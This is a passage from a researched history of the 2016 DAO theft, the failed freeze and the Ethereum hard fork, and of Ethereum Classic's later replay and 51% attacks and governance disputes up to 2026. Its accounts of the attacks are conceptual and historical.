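The attacker could not spend the stolen ether immediately. On the day of the attack, Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, told users that the ether was in a child DAO and would stay there for about 27 days (Buterin 2016, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*). He wanted to use that time to discuss how token holders might recover their money. The child DAO's creation period was due to end on 14 July. The contract's rules then required a 14-day vote before the attacker could pay the ether out, so the earliest possible date was 28 July.

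The delay that made it awkward for honest members to leave also held the attacker's ether in place. The instant withdrawals that Mark and colleagues recommended would have protected members from being trapped, but with the same programming error they would have let the attacker take the ether that day. The delay helped only because everyone could see where the ether was and someone outside The DAO might be able to act, since nothing inside it could cancel the attacker's balance.

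### Theft or use of the contract as written

Many people called the withdrawal a theft. Others thought the attacker had done only what the contract allowed, and The DAO's own terms gave this view a good deal of support. According to the website that explained the token sale, the code on the blockchain set out all the terms, the site's own descriptions were only educational, and the code prevailed if the two conflicted.

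An anonymous letter that circulated the day after the attack made this argument. The writer claimed to be the attacker, described the repeated payments as a feature that rewarded people for splitting, and threatened legal action against anyone who tried to take the ether back. Nobody established that the letter was genuine.

A post on Hacking Distributed made a similar case without defending the attacker's character. It argued that calling something a hack requires a specification of what the program was meant to do, and that The DAO had none. The code was the only statement of its terms, the post said, and the attacker had read it more carefully than the developers had. It added that if the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would have kept it and called that the new way of doing business.

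The DAO did have a specification of sorts for splitting. The white paper says that members who split move "their portion of the ether" to the new DAO, and a comment in the deployed source file describes splitDAO as sending the caller's portion and destroying the caller's tokens. Both make clear that 10 tokens were not supposed to yield 30 ether. But comments do not affect how a program runs, and The DAO's terms had ranked every description below the code. The terms therefore settled any conflict between the descriptions and the code in the attacker's favour, at least among people who had accepted them.

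A court might not have agreed. A private agreement doesn't decide what counts as theft in criminal law, and the white paper had warned that the legal status of DAOs was unsettled. Reyes describes the attacker as one of The DAO's members, and reports that many people thought the participants might legally be partners in a general partnership. Most of them would not have wanted this, since partners can be personally liable for losses. It would also have weakened the attacker's defence, because partners generally owe each other unwritten duties.

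The white-hat drain made it harder to argue from the code alone. The rescuers had used the same method as the attacker to take more ether, also without a vote. Anyone who thought the code authorised whatever it allowed had to accept both withdrawals. Approving of one and condemning the other meant judging what each party intended to do with the money, which the contract could not record.

The terms also applied only to members of The DAO, for whom they made the code the final authority. The code ran on the computers of Ethereum's miners and node operators, who did not accept those terms by running a node. Hacking Distributed expected the miners to freeze the funds, but expressed unease about going further. The post asked how a smart contract was better than a paper one if people could reverse it whenever it produced a bad result.

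## From a failed freeze to the hard fork, June and July 2016

Only the people who ran Ethereum's software could remedy the theft, and they had until 28 July, when the attacker could first withdraw the ether. They first tried a soft fork that would freeze the ether, and when that failed, they turned to a hard fork that would move it.

### A freeze put to the miners

*DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) announced the freeze on 24 June. It was an option in a new release of Geth, a program that many people used to run an Ethereum node. Miners who enforced it would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or a child DAO. Only a few approved accounts could still withdraw ether, to return it to its owners. The rule could not distinguish the attacker's child DAO from an honest member's and would have frozen both, so the developers proposed a later patch to release the honest members' child DAOs.

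Miners voted on the freeze through the gas limit, which caps how much computation a block can contain. Ethereum measures and charges for computation in units called gas, and whoever mines a block can raise or lower the limit slightly. Miners who wanted the freeze started Geth with an extra option that pushed the limit down from 4.7 million towards 3.14 million. The freeze would begin if the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, due around 30 June. Miners who did not update their software counted as opponents, because the old version kept the limit where it was.

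The vote would have bound miners who opposed the freeze. Those who had updated their software would have enforced it anyway. A miner running old software might have included a forbidden withdrawal in a block, which the majority would have rejected. That miner would have lost the block reward or ended up on a separate network.

Many miners belonged to pools, which combine their members' computing power and share the rewards. In a forum thread, *DAO soft fork voting on Ethpool & Ethermine*, one member complained that only 18.76% of a pool's computing power had voted for the freeze, yet all of it would be used to enforce it. About 6% had voted against, and three-quarters had not voted. Another member replied that elections don't count people who stay at home as voting no.

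### Unpaid work

In a post on Hacking Distributed ten days after the theft, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Emin Gün Sirer described a serious flaw in the freeze. Normally the sender of a transaction pays for gas even if the transaction fails, which makes it expensive to swamp miners with useless computation. But Ethereum's rules provided no way to charge for a transaction that failed because it touched a frozen DAO. A miner enforcing the freeze had to leave the transaction out of the block and collected no fee.

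An attacker could exploit this in four steps.

1. She writes a transaction that performs a million pointless calculations and then calls splitDAO on a frozen contract.
2. She offers a very high price for gas, so miners choose her transaction ahead of others.
3. A miner runs the calculations, reaches the forbidden call and has to discard the transaction.
4. She has paid nothing, so she does it again.

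Nobody would lose ether this way, but miners could waste so much time that most blocks came out empty. Miners could not reliably spot these transactions in advance, because a program can disguise the address it will call, and no general method can predict what every program will do without running it. Hess and his co-authors thought that limiting the gas per transaction, or banning senders who touched a frozen DAO, would make the attack less efficient without preventing it. Ordinary nodes could test transactions before passing them to miners, but an attacker could write one that behaved harmlessly until a particular block number and then called the frozen contract.

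The Ethereum Foundation confirmed the problem on its blog on 28 June. In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) rated its likelihood and severity as high and noted that the community could avoid it by voting down the freeze. He saw no urgent need to block transactions, because as far as he knew nobody could get ether out of the affected DAOs before 14 July. Miners began to reverse their votes within hours, the freeze never took effect, and the developers withdrew the release.

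Sirer argued more broadly in Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* that any majority of miners that tried to exclude transactions based on what the transactions did would expose itself to the same attack, so even a corrupt majority could not censor Ethereum in that way. Bitcoin had no such protection. "Inherently" is probably too strong, since Sirer conceded that miners could still refuse transactions on easily visible grounds, such as the sender's address. He was also reasoning about an attack that nobody had carried out. And his argument applied only to miners who excluded transactions while keeping the rest of Ethereum's rules, so the DAO attacker had no protection if the community installed software that changed the balances.

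He also objected to soft forks in general, because a majority of miners can impose them on people who cannot refuse. Objectors can refuse a hard fork by carrying on under the old rules, if enough others join them. The flaw had ruled out a temporary freeze, so the community had to choose between doing nothing and making a permanent change that dissenters could decline.

### The hard fork, block by block

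Wilcke (2016) published the plan on the Ethereum Foundation's blog on 15 July, in *To fork or not to fork*. He wrote that there was no right choice and that neither the foundation nor any other single body could decide. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) later documented what the software did. Ethereum Improvement Proposals, or EIPs, are the standard format for describing changes to Ethereum. The network was adding about 6,000 blocks a day, so the block numbers give approximate dates.

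| Block | Approximate date in July 2016 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1,880,000 | 13 or 14 | Cut-off for the list of accounts to empty |
| 1,883,496 | 14 | Refund contract goes onto the blockchain |
| 1,894,000 | 16 | Carbonvote tally sets Geth's default |
| 1,920,000 | 20 | Ether moves to the refund contract |
| 1,920,000 to 1,920,009 | 20 | Blocks on the new branch carry a marker |

The list had more than 100 accounts: The DAO, all its child DAOs, and the extraBalance account of each. The child DAOs included the attacker's, the white hats', and those of members who had left honestly.

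Carbonvote was an online poll in which one ether counted as one vote. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) describes the fork as having been "finalised via carbonvote", but the poll decided only whether Geth would follow the fork by default. The tally came about a day after Wilcke's post, so anyone who first heard of the poll there had very little time to vote. The result favoured the fork, so anyone who installed the new release and changed nothing would join the new branch. Someone who wanted the old branch could start Geth with the "oppose-dao-fork" option or not update.

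At the start of block 1,920,000, every updated node moved the ether from the listed accounts to the refund contract, without any signed transaction authorising it. Each block contains a fingerprint of all the balances, so nodes running the old software calculated a different fingerprint and rejected the block.

For ten blocks, miners on the new branch also had to write "dao-hard-fork" in a field they could normally fill as they liked. Updated software rejected any block in that range without the marker, so it could not follow the old branch by mistake.

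The refund contract paid 1 ether for every 100 tokens. It took a member's tokens before sending the ether, the reverse of splitDAO's order. A second function let The DAO's curators withdraw whatever the contract did not owe to token holders:

surplus = ether in the contract + ether already refunded − ether owed on all tokens at the start

Suppose the contract starts with 1,050 ether and the tokens entitle their holders to 1,000. After members have withdrawn 400, the contract holds 650, and the surplus is still 650 + 400 − 1,000 = 50 ether. The curators can withdraw that surplus at any point without reducing anyone's refund. The actual surplus was for late buyers, who had paid more than 1 ether per 100 tokens, and for awkward cases the exploit had created. Those cases presumably included members who had already split, because they had no tokens left to hand in.

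The hard fork therefore gave most members better terms than The DAO's own exit procedure, which took at least 48 days and returned none of the surplus. CoinDesk reported that members withdrew about 43% of the refund contract's 11.58 million ether in the first six hours. The 1,188 withdrawals averaged roughly 4,200 ether each, although exchanges acting for many customers may have made some of the larger ones.

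### No blocks undone

People often describe the fork as a reversal of the blockchain. Fortune (2016) called it a "full rollback" of the malicious transactions. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) goes further and describes Ethereum as returning to a point before the hack. Junion's video *The DAO hack* (2021), whose transcript is on Ethereum's website, describes the community as undoing every transaction involved.

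The fork made a single direct edit to certain balances, 33 days after the theft, and removed no blocks. Detrio calls this an "irregular state change". Both branches share every block up to 1,919,999, including those in which the attacker drained The DAO, and anyone can still look up those transactions on the new branch. A rollback to 17 June would have discarded about 200,000 blocks. A shop that had accepted ether on 1 July would have lost the payment, even if neither it nor its customer had ever heard of The DAO.

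The edit did much less damage to bystanders than a rollback would have, but it did not resolve the critics' objections, because it still took ether out of accounts without a valid transaction. It also targeted particular accounts, whereas a rollback would at least have cancelled everybody's payments alike.

A blockchain with formal voting can run into the same difficulty. In 2022, token holders on the Juno network considered cutting one very large holder's balance. CoinDesk (2022) explained that a vote on Juno could automatically change settings such as future issuance but not existing balances, so cutting the balance would also require a hard fork.

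### How much consent there was

Supporters could point to large majorities among both miners and voters, but the figures measure different things.

| Measure | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pool votes before the fork | Mining power of major pools that voted yes | 54% |
| Carbonvote result | Ether whose owners voted | 87.28% for, 12.72% against |
| Carbonvote turnout | Voting ether as a share of all ether | 4.5% |
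| Mining after the fork | Mining power on the new branch | About 85% |

The exact carbonvote result comes from *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019), which calls the voters token holders and investors, although the poll counted ether rather than DAO tokens. The turnout figure comes from Buterin's *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017), and Golstein repeated it in *Vitalik Buterin* (2017), a report on that essay. Together, the result and the turnout figure imply that yes votes represented about 4% of all ether. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* wrongly said that 87% of ether holders had voted for the fork.

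OpenSea gives raw totals of 3.96 million ether for and 0.57 million against, which produce almost the same split but a turnout of over 5%. That count may be from a later date, since the poll was still receiving votes after the tally.

The owners of the 95.5% of ether that was not voted may not have objected. Some had not heard of the poll or did not care. Carbonvote also ignored votes from known exchange addresses, and the ether inside The DAO, about 15% of the supply, could not be used to vote. But with turnout so low, a few rich holders could swing the result. Buterin's essay reproduced a fork critic's chart in which a single voter had a separate category.

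The 54% reported in *Blockchain Governance* (2020) is compatible with the 85% that Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), because the first is a vote and the second is what miners did after the fork. New coins are worth little on a branch that nobody uses, so even miners who disliked the fork had a reason to join it once it looked likely to win. Buterin's later essay similarly compares votes and announcements to flags that tell people when to move, which people follow largely because they expect others to. On that account, the 85% is good evidence that miners had coordinated but weaker evidence that they approved.

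Jentzsch, who wrote The DAO's white paper, called it "an outstanding accomplishment" that the community had reached consensus in the time available. The law professor Angela Walch thought a small group had decided for everyone else. She argues in *In Code(rs) We Trust* (2019) that leading developers act much like fiduciaries, people such as trustees and company directors whom others entrust with power over their property. The developers chose to treat the event as a theft, wrote the software that would reverse it and persuaded miners to run it. Their decision affected everyone with money on Ethereum, including people who had never invested in The DAO.

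### Arguments over the rescue

The immediate case for the fork was that it would save members from a heavy loss. Hess, Keefer and Sirer estimated that members would lose between 30% and 100% of their investment without any fork. The white hats held most of the ether, and if they could keep it safe, members would get back about 0.70 ether for each ether they had put in. The hard fork also returned the attacker's share to members and ended the contest between hackers inside the child DAOs. Its supporters thought that letting someone profit from a programming mistake was wrong and probably unlawful.

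They also worried about Ethereum itself. Its developers already planned to replace miners with validators, whose influence would depend on the size of their deposits. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* describes the fear that a single hostile holder with 5% of all ether would then have great influence. OpenSea puts the figure at 15%, but that was The DAO's whole treasury, most of which the white hats had secured. Some people also feared that regulators would step in if the community did nothing.

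Opponents replied that Ethereum had worked as designed and that the fault was in one badly written contract. If the community was willing to edit the ledger to correct that contract, users could no longer rely on other contracts running as written. Todd (2016), in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, imagined Buterin answering the door to an FBI agent who wanted help with a hack at an exchange, or to a Russian official who wanted an American exchange's funds frozen. Developers who had shown that they could intervene would find it harder to refuse such requests.

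Ethereum's record does not support this fear, at least for the first five years. Junion noted in December 2021 that there had been no further bailouts, although thefts of more than $50 million continued. This is somewhat reassuring about the precedent, but it makes the exception for The DAO harder to justify to later victims, who lost similar sums and got no fork. Junion explains the exception by arguing that The DAO was too big to fail.

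Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, opposed the fork but was more interested in who would decide. He asked how its supporters could prove that the community backed them. Anyone could rig an online poll, and a government could flood the debate with fake supporters. If the developers published an official release with the fork already switched on, he argued, they would in effect have made the decision, because in a crisis such releases are "highly persuasive at best, coercive at worst". He wanted a vote built into the protocol, with one vote per coin, so that the result would take effect without further approval.

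The carbonvote partly limited the developers' discretion by tying Geth's default to a public count of coins. But the developers still chose the question, the timing and the software, and the result was not binding.

Whether Todd's binding vote would have been better depends largely on vote buying. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that every open voting system of this kind is vulnerable to bribery and coercion. Buterin's essay makes a related argument for advisory votes. If somebody buys an advisory vote, people can agree to ignore the result and decline to install the software, whereas a binding vote takes effect automatically and objectors have to organise a hard fork to undo it. Todd's proposal would have taken power away from the developers but also removed this safeguard. He admitted that counting coins was imperfect, since it gave no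 weight to people who had invested time instead of money.

Todd also wrote that many of Ethereum's core developers, perhaps most, had a conflict of interest because they had significant money at stake. Walch cites a Reddit thread from 29 June 2016 alleging that one of them owned about $115,000 worth of DAO tokens. Commenters in the thread demanded that everyone with influence declare their holdings. Todd was also troubled by a message from Slock.it on the day of the theft, asking for the identity of anyone organising opposition to a hard fork.

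A token holding doesn't prove that a developer supported the fork to get money back. Developers who owned ether also had a reason to protect Ethereum's reputation, and they could sincerely disagree about whether the fork would help or harm it. Still, it was reasonable to ask for disclosure, because users were relying on the developers' judgement and could not tell how much money the developers stood to recover. Todd had an interest of his own, since he was a developer of Bitcoin, a competing currency.

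### Departure or amendment

The hard fork can be read as a mass departure or as an amendment. On the first reading, most users left a ledger that protected the attacker's balance, set up a near copy without that balance, and took the name with them. Walch describes it in almost the same way, saying the ledger followed the miners, "taking the Ethereum name and primary developers with it". Todd thought the result would arguably be a new currency. On the second reading, nobody left, and the community changed a rule that had only ever been a promise.

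The outcome for the dissenters supports the first reading. An amendment binds the people who vote against it, but anyone who rejected the hard fork could keep the old software, balances and rules. Some people kept that branch running, and the attacker still had the ether there. In the club example, this is as if the 70 had left with a copy of the treasury while the 30 kept the original.

It is hard to describe the majority as the ones who left, because leavers normally lose the name, as the LibreOffice developers did. On Ethereum, the foundation and the main developers went with the majority. Geth's default setting also moved ordinary users to the new branch, so someone who installed the July release switched without doing anything that felt like leaving. The dissenters had to find new developers, and their branch had much less mining power, which made it easier to attack.

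The case for amendment begins with the fact that Ethereum had no clause forbidding its users from editing balances through new software. Opponents said the project had been sold to them as immutable, but that expectation was not written into the code. Buterin's essay, published the year after the fork, defends leaving such guarantees as unwritten expectations. He argues that someone can obey a written guarantee to the letter while defeating its purpose, and that users can run whatever software they like in any case. If he is right, Ethereum had no unamendable rule for the fork to get around.

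But unlike an amendment, this fork did not change a rule for the future. Detrio notes that the protocol stayed the same, and after the edit, balances could again change only through valid transactions. *Earl of Etherereums Case* (2016), an essay on the legal side of the affair, describes the larger group as "making a specific exception". The fork was closer to the club's treasurer signing one forbidden cheque than to the members striking out clause 7. Calling the rule a promise doesn't answer the objection either, because people who had bought ether relying on that promise could still complain that the community had broken it.

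Departure describes the mechanism better than amendment does, since it explains how the minority could keep the old rule. To most users the fork felt like an amendment, or at least a correction, and if nobody had kept mining the old branch, departure and amendment would have differed little in practice. Neither description applies to The DAO itself, whose contract kept the same unalterable code on both branches. Its members got their ether back only because the underlying ledger forked, which required the help of miners and developers who had never agreed to The DAO's terms.

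## Ethereum Classic and those who kept the old chain, 2016 to 2026

Few people expected the branch that rejected the hard fork to last, because nearly all the miners had left it. In *Stick a fork in it*, Kiffer, Levin and Mislove used data from full nodes on both branches to reconstruct what followed. Ethereum adjusted the difficulty of its mining puzzle to aim for a block every 14 seconds, but the rules limited how much the difficulty could change from one block to the next. The remaining miners therefore faced a puzzle set for a much larger network. The average gap between blocks rose above 1,200 seconds and took almost two days to return to normal.

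Kiffer and colleagues estimate that the old branch lost roughly 90% of its nodes, but they inferred this from block production, which measures mining power rather than the number of nodes. A gap of 1,200 seconds between blocks suggests that only about 1% of the mining power was left at the lowest point.

### A coin with a price

Few miners stayed. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, counted three mining pools serving the old branch that July. CoinJournal's *The Night Poloniex Listed Ethereum Classic* follows a miner called Wiz, who worked out from how often he found blocks that the whole network was making about 30 billion guesses a second (30 GH/s). He was mining speculatively, and within hours he noticed he had more than $20,000 worth of a coin that had barely had a market before.

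Around 24 July, four days after the fork, the American exchange Poloniex became the first large exchange to list the old branch's coin, under the symbol ETC. The price rose by more than 380% in 24 hours. By 25 July, SiliconANGLE's *Ethereum Classic takes off following Ethereum hard fork* (2016) was reporting that some miners and exchanges had begun supporting the old branch. *Ethereum Hard Fork Creates Competing Currencies as Support for Ethereum Classic Rises* put the old branch's mining power that month at 5.7% of the new branch's. Another exchange, Bitfinex, announced in *Ethereum Classic Launch* that it had credited every customer who held ether at the fork with the same amount of ETC.

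A listing mattered so much because miners earn coins, and coins that nobody buys don't pay for electricity. Kiffer and colleagues calculated how many guesses a miner needed, on average, to earn one dollar on each branch:

guesses per dollar = difficulty ÷ (5 coins per block × price of one coin)

From September 2016 to March 2017, mining returns on the two branches were almost identical. Miners could use the same machines on either branch, so they could switch to whichever paid better, which raised its difficulty until the advantage disappeared. A coin that sold for a tenth of ether's price would therefore attract roughly a tenth as much mining power. Miners didn't need to share the old branch's principles to mine it, as long as somebody would buy the coins.

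Ethereum Classic's organisers had principled reasons for keeping the old chain. One organiser, known as Arvicco, told CoinDesk that the coin's value rested on a commitment to "open, censorship-resistant, immutable blockchains". Buyers may have believed this, or they may have bought the coin because they expected others to believe it.

The old branch was easy to attack in its first week. On 24 July Chandler Guo, co-founder of the mining company Bitbank, announced that he would attack it with 98 GH/s, over three times Wiz's estimate of the entire network's hash rate. Bitbank distanced itself from the threat, and Guo ended up defending the old branch. He had justified the attack by saying that software projects shouldn't do evil, and he later told DeMartino, in an interview for CoinJournal, that he opposed the hard fork because of the same principle, "Don't do evil."

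### The Declaration of Independence

Those who kept the old chain now needed a new name and chose Ethereum Classic. Ethereum Classic's Declaration of Independence, modelled on the American one, accuses the leaders of the Ethereum Foundation of "a long train of abuses" and lists five grievances. The first two are that the foundation rushed out code to blacklist transactions for the failed freeze, and then did not treat the failure as a warning. The third is that it first called carbonvote unofficial and then relied on it the day before deciding to fork. The last two are that it rushed the hard fork and left out protection against replay attacks.

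The grievances rest partly on an argument about fungibility, the principle that every unit of a currency is as good as any other. After the fork, the attacker's ether was worth less than anyone else's because a majority disapproved of how the attacker had got it. The Declaration concedes that rescuing The DAO's members "felt right" at first glance, but asks who is entitled to decide such things in a community spread over many countries and legal systems.

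The Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence says in its central clause, which begins "Code is law", that "transactions or ledger history cannot for any reason be reversed or modified". A second clause allows forks only for "updating or upgrading the technology on which Ethereum Classic operates".

The Declaration put in writing a promise that Ethereum had left unwritten, but no code enforced it. Nodes check signatures and balances, not whether a software release follows the Declaration. The document only encourages people not to change its principles by edict. The rule is unamendable as written, but it holds only while enough people refuse to install software that breaks it.

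### Payments that worked twice

The fifth grievance was practical. Mara had 10 coins when the chain split, which left her with 10 on each branch. At first, anyone could copy a payment she made on one branch to the other, so she could not be sure of spending the two sets separately.

1. She signs a message that pays a shop 4 coins and sends it to the Ethereum Classic network.
2. The shop receives 4 ETC, then sends the same signed message to the Ethereum network.
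3. Ethereum's nodes find the same account, a valid signature and a balance of 10, so they process the payment too.

She now has 6 coins on each branch. If an old coin sells for $2 and a new one for $7, she has paid $36 instead of the $8 she intended. This is called a replay attack. Exchanges were also exposed to it, because a customer who withdrew ether could replay the exchange's payment on the old chain and collect the same amount of ETC.

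Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, recommended a splitter contract as the first defence. A user gave it two addresses, one for her ether and one for her ETC. The contract could tell which branch it was running on, so it sent the coins to a different address on each. A later payment from either address would fail on the other branch, where that address was empty. Buterin advised people to try the contract with a very small amount first. He also asked the Ethereum Classic community to consider its own hard fork to change the transaction format.

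The lasting remedy was EIP-155, which adds a chain identification number to the data a user signs. Ethereum uses 1 and Ethereum Classic uses 61, so a signature made for one chain is invalid on the other. Ethereum adopted the change on 22 November 2016 in the Spurious Dragon upgrade, which *EIP-607* (Beregszaszi, 2017) places at block 2,675,000. Ethereum Classic followed on 13 January 2017.

Both chains still accepted the old format, so people whose wallets used it remained exposed. Kiffer and colleagues found hundreds of copied transactions a day as late as spring 2017, mostly from Ethereum to Ethereum Classic. Some were probably harmless, since an owner might want to make the same payment on both chains.

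The grievance is partly fair, because everyone on the new branch had to install new software for the fork anyway, which made it the easiest time to change the format. But the developers had to finish before the attacker could withdraw, and hardly anyone expected there to be a second network that users would need protection from.

### Hiring a majority

Being the smaller branch harmed Ethereum Classic much more later. When two versions of recent history compete, nodes follow the one with more computational work behind it. Someone who controls more mining power than all the other miners combined can therefore replace the latest blocks, which is called a majority or 51% attack.

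Suppose an attacker deposits 50,000 ETC at an exchange while secretly mining a branch in which those coins go to another account of her own. The exchange waits for some blocks to be added on top of her deposit, then credits her, and she trades the coins for bitcoin and withdraws it. Then she publishes her branch. It contains more work, so the nodes switch to it and the deposit disappears from the ledger, leaving her with both the ETC and the bitcoin. She can't take coins from strangers' accounts because she can't forge their signatures, so the losses fall mainly on exchanges and others who gave something in return for a payment.

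Coinbase, a large American exchange, detected an attack of this kind on 5 January 2019 and suspended ETC transfers. It first counted 88,500 ETC in double spends (about $460,000), then raised the total to 219,500 ETC (about $1.1 million) as it found more. ITPro's *Coinbase halts trading of Ethereum Classic after attack* reports that the attack affected more than 100 blocks. Ethereum Classic's developers at first disputed that an attack was happening, according to ESJ's *ETC Blockchain Hack* (2019).

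Ethereum Classic suffered three more 51% attacks in August 2020. The first ran overnight from 31 July and replaced 3,693 blocks. CoinDesk's *Ethereum Classic Suffers Second 51% Attack in a Week* (2020) reports that the attacker stole over 800,000 ETC, worth about $5.6 million. The second attack came within five days and replaced about 4,000 blocks. The third, on 29 August, replaced more than 7,000 blocks, about two days of mining, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020).

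The attacks were cheap because Ethereum Classic shared its mining method with a far bigger network. If two chains have 100 units of mining power between them and the smaller has 2, an attacker needs only slightly more than 2 of the other 98 for a few hours. Bitquery, a blockchain data company that analysed the first 2020 attack, found that the attacker had rented the power. Honest miners lost the rewards for every block the attacker replaced. Ethereum Classic's mining power fell by nearly 20% in the few days before CoinDesk reported the second attack, which made the next one even cheaper.

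The community did not edit anyone's balance in response. Finance Magnates' *Ethereum Classic Hit by 51% Attack Allegedly Worth $460,000* reports that in 2019 the developers asked exchanges to wait for at least 400 more blocks before trusting a payment, or about an hour and a half at 14 seconds a block. By 29 August 2020 they were asking for more than 10,000 blocks, or over a day and a half, and ForkLog quotes them as saying they were also testing limits on how many blocks a reorganisation could replace. Waiting protects exchanges but makes the coin slow to use.

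These attacks removed confirmed transactions from the ledger, which the Declaration says must never happen. Emin Gün Sirer, one of the computer scientists who had criticised The DAO's rules, called a deep reorganisation a complete failure of immutability, according to crypto.news. *Blockchain Attacks and the Fight for Immutability*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, was milder, calling immutability a "potentially costly oversimplification". The attacks put the two halves of the Declaration's central clause in conflict. Under the code, the attacker's branch was the valid one because it had the most work, so treating code as law meant accepting a reversal of history. The Declaration could commit the community not to rewrite the ledger, but it could not prevent an outsider with rented machines from doing so.

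The danger shrank when Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022. An attacker could no longer borrow machines from that larger network, although other coins that run on similar hardware still exist. Two months earlier, Buterin had recommended Ethereum Classic to the miners who would lose their work, calling it a very welcoming community (Fortune, 2022). Many of them moved, and the price of ETC rose by as much as 28%, according to a later Fortune report (2022).

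### What the old chain did change

Ethereum Classic has had many hard forks of its own. One early change removed the "difficulty bomb", a rule inherited from Ethereum that would gradually make mining so hard that everyone would have to move to validators. The encyclopedia article *Ethereum Classic* explains that the rule was removed because Ethereum Classic meant to keep its miners.

Ethereum Classic also capped its money supply. Ethereum had no fixed limit on the number of coins. Under ECIP-1017, an Ethereum Classic improvement proposal, the reward for mining a block falls by a fifth every 5 million blocks, from 5 ETC to 4, then 3.2, and so on. The total supply therefore approaches a ceiling but never exceeds it.

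Ethereum Classic's later upgrades mostly borrowed from Ethereum, the branch it had refused to join. One was Atlantis, in 2019, and Cryptonewz's *Ethereum Classic to Accelerate ‘Greater Collaboration’ with Ethereum* presents closer work with Ethereum as the upgrade's aim. In August 2020, CoinDesk described Ethereum Classic's last few hard forks as nearly copies of Ethereum's.

None of these changes altered an existing balance or a past transaction. The community allows changes to how the software treats future blocks, but not to the existing record. This test is easy to apply, but it is looser than the Declaration, which permits forks only to update or upgrade technology. The ceiling on the money supply is hard to describe as a technical upgrade, and it cost miners income they would have earned under the old rules.

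A change that the rules permit can still be too divisive to make. In February 2022 developers considered rejecting ECIP-1049, which would have replaced the mining algorithm. *ETC Core Devs Call 22* (r0n1n, 2022) records the concern that the change could split the chain again.

### The Olympia dispute

The supply ceiling has since become close to sacred itself. It features in a dispute over Olympia, a set of proposals by Cody Burns and Chris Mercer to give Ethereum Classic a treasury. Since 2021 every Ethereum transaction has included a base fee, which the network destroys. Ethereum Classic has no such fee. *The ETC Fee Market Debate* (Burns, López León and Mandiri, 2025), a summary written jointly by people from both camps, reports general agreement that the fee mechanism is worth having. The two camps disagree about who should get the money. Olympia would send it to a treasury for development,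 while a rival proposal by Istora Mandiri and Diego López León would give it to miners.

Burns and Mercer (2025), in *ECIP 1111*, argue that the change respects immutability because it does not reinterpret past blocks or alter the supply schedule. They also have a practical case, since Ethereum Classic's software is four upgrades behind Ethereum's and has no steady funding. Opponents reply that a built-in treasury changes the rules set out in the founding documents and that people could try to take control of it.

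Both sides have a point. Olympia would pass the test that the community applied to the supply schedule. But a fee that every user must pay into a common fund fits badly with the Declaration's clause on funding, which lets anyone pay for development project by project through open crowdfunding.

The treasury would collect very little. Burns and Mercer sampled blocks over 28 days up to August 2026 and found that 76% were empty. The average block used 35,414 units of gas, and their proposal sets a minimum fee of one billionth of an ETC per unit. At roughly 6,400 blocks a day, that comes to about 0.23 ETC a day. Even if every block reached the current limit of 8 million units, the minimum fee would bring in only about 51 ETC a day.

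The treasury's design relies on forking as a safeguard. *ECIP 1112* (Burns and Mercer, 2025) calls the treasury the Sovereignty Vault and fixes its address in the software that nodes run, so only another hard fork can redirect the fees. Whoever holds the authority to upgrade the vault can still replace the contract at that address. If someone captured that authority, the remedy would be a hard fork that sends future fees elsewhere, but the money already in the vault would be lost.

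Mercer said in March 2026 that the software was functionally complete and in internal testing, according to Ethereum Classic's notes of a community call. In May, *Olympia Upgrade* (2026), a post by the upgrade's backers, claimed that the upgrade was on track to go live before 2027. In late November the main proposals were still drafts that listed the activation block as "TBD" for both the test network and the main one. Ethereum Classic's *ECIP 1121*, a separate draft that collects technical improvements unrelated to the treasury, also had no activation block.

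One opponent is López León, who maintains the main software for running a node. He said on a call in March that he could not support the treasury, according to notes published by Ethereum Classic. A petition calling Olympia contrary to the founding principles had only 20 signatories in April, according to Ethereum Classic's notes from another call. An earlier, similar plan, ECIP-1098, prompted the essay *Arguing against the proposed protocol-layer treasury for Ethereum Classic*, which warned of an "agonizing chain-split event". A community member later recalled in an Ethereum forum thread, *Validator Redirected Revenue*, that the community debated the idea in 2021 and decided against it.

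The notes from the fiftieth community call in April (Ethereum Classic, 2026) describe how another split might go. Both branches would use chain number 61, so EIP-155 would not stop replay attacks between them. One participant expected exchanges to delist the coin because it was too small to be worth the confusion. Mandiri, who hosted the call and wrote the rival proposal, pointed out that no official body owns the name, so Olympia's backers have as much right to it as anyone. He also feared that Olympia could win by default if nobody objected. These warnings come from one side of the argument, but default software and a contested name did help decide the outcome in 2016. Both worked against the minority who kept the old chain, and members of that minority now disagree with each other about both.

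### Both chains in 2026

Ethereum Classic was worth $119 million in early September 2016, making it the sixth-largest cryptocurrency (Morris (2016), *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum’s Epic Fail*). Ten years later it is worth about $1 billion, 96% below its peak, and the network collects only a few dollars in fees on an ordinary day (BTC-ECHO, *Dieses Krypto-Projekt ist Milliarden wert, obwohl es kaum genutzt wird*). Faran and Granot (2025), in *Philosophical Foundations of Cryptocurrency Splits*, calculate that it made up 0.9% of the combined value of Ethereum and Ethereum Classic in January 2025. Ethereum Classic now has more mining power than Ethereum, which has had no miners since 2022 (Investing News Network (2026), *Glamsterdam's Impact on Ethereum*).

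Faran and Granot call this a decisive victory for the Ethereum side, but that goes too far as a verdict on immutability, because Ethereum also kept the name, the developers and most of the applications. Faran and Granot themselves say they have not tried to separate ideology from brand recognition and money.

The attacker lost the stolen coins on the new chain but kept all of them on Ethereum Classic. By early September 2016 the child DAO's waiting periods had ended and the attacker could sell. Morris, citing *Bitcoin Magazine*, put the holding at about 5% of all ETC, worth around $7 million. The same coins had been worth roughly $55 million on the day of the theft, but most of that value was lost to the old chain when the majority moved to the new one.

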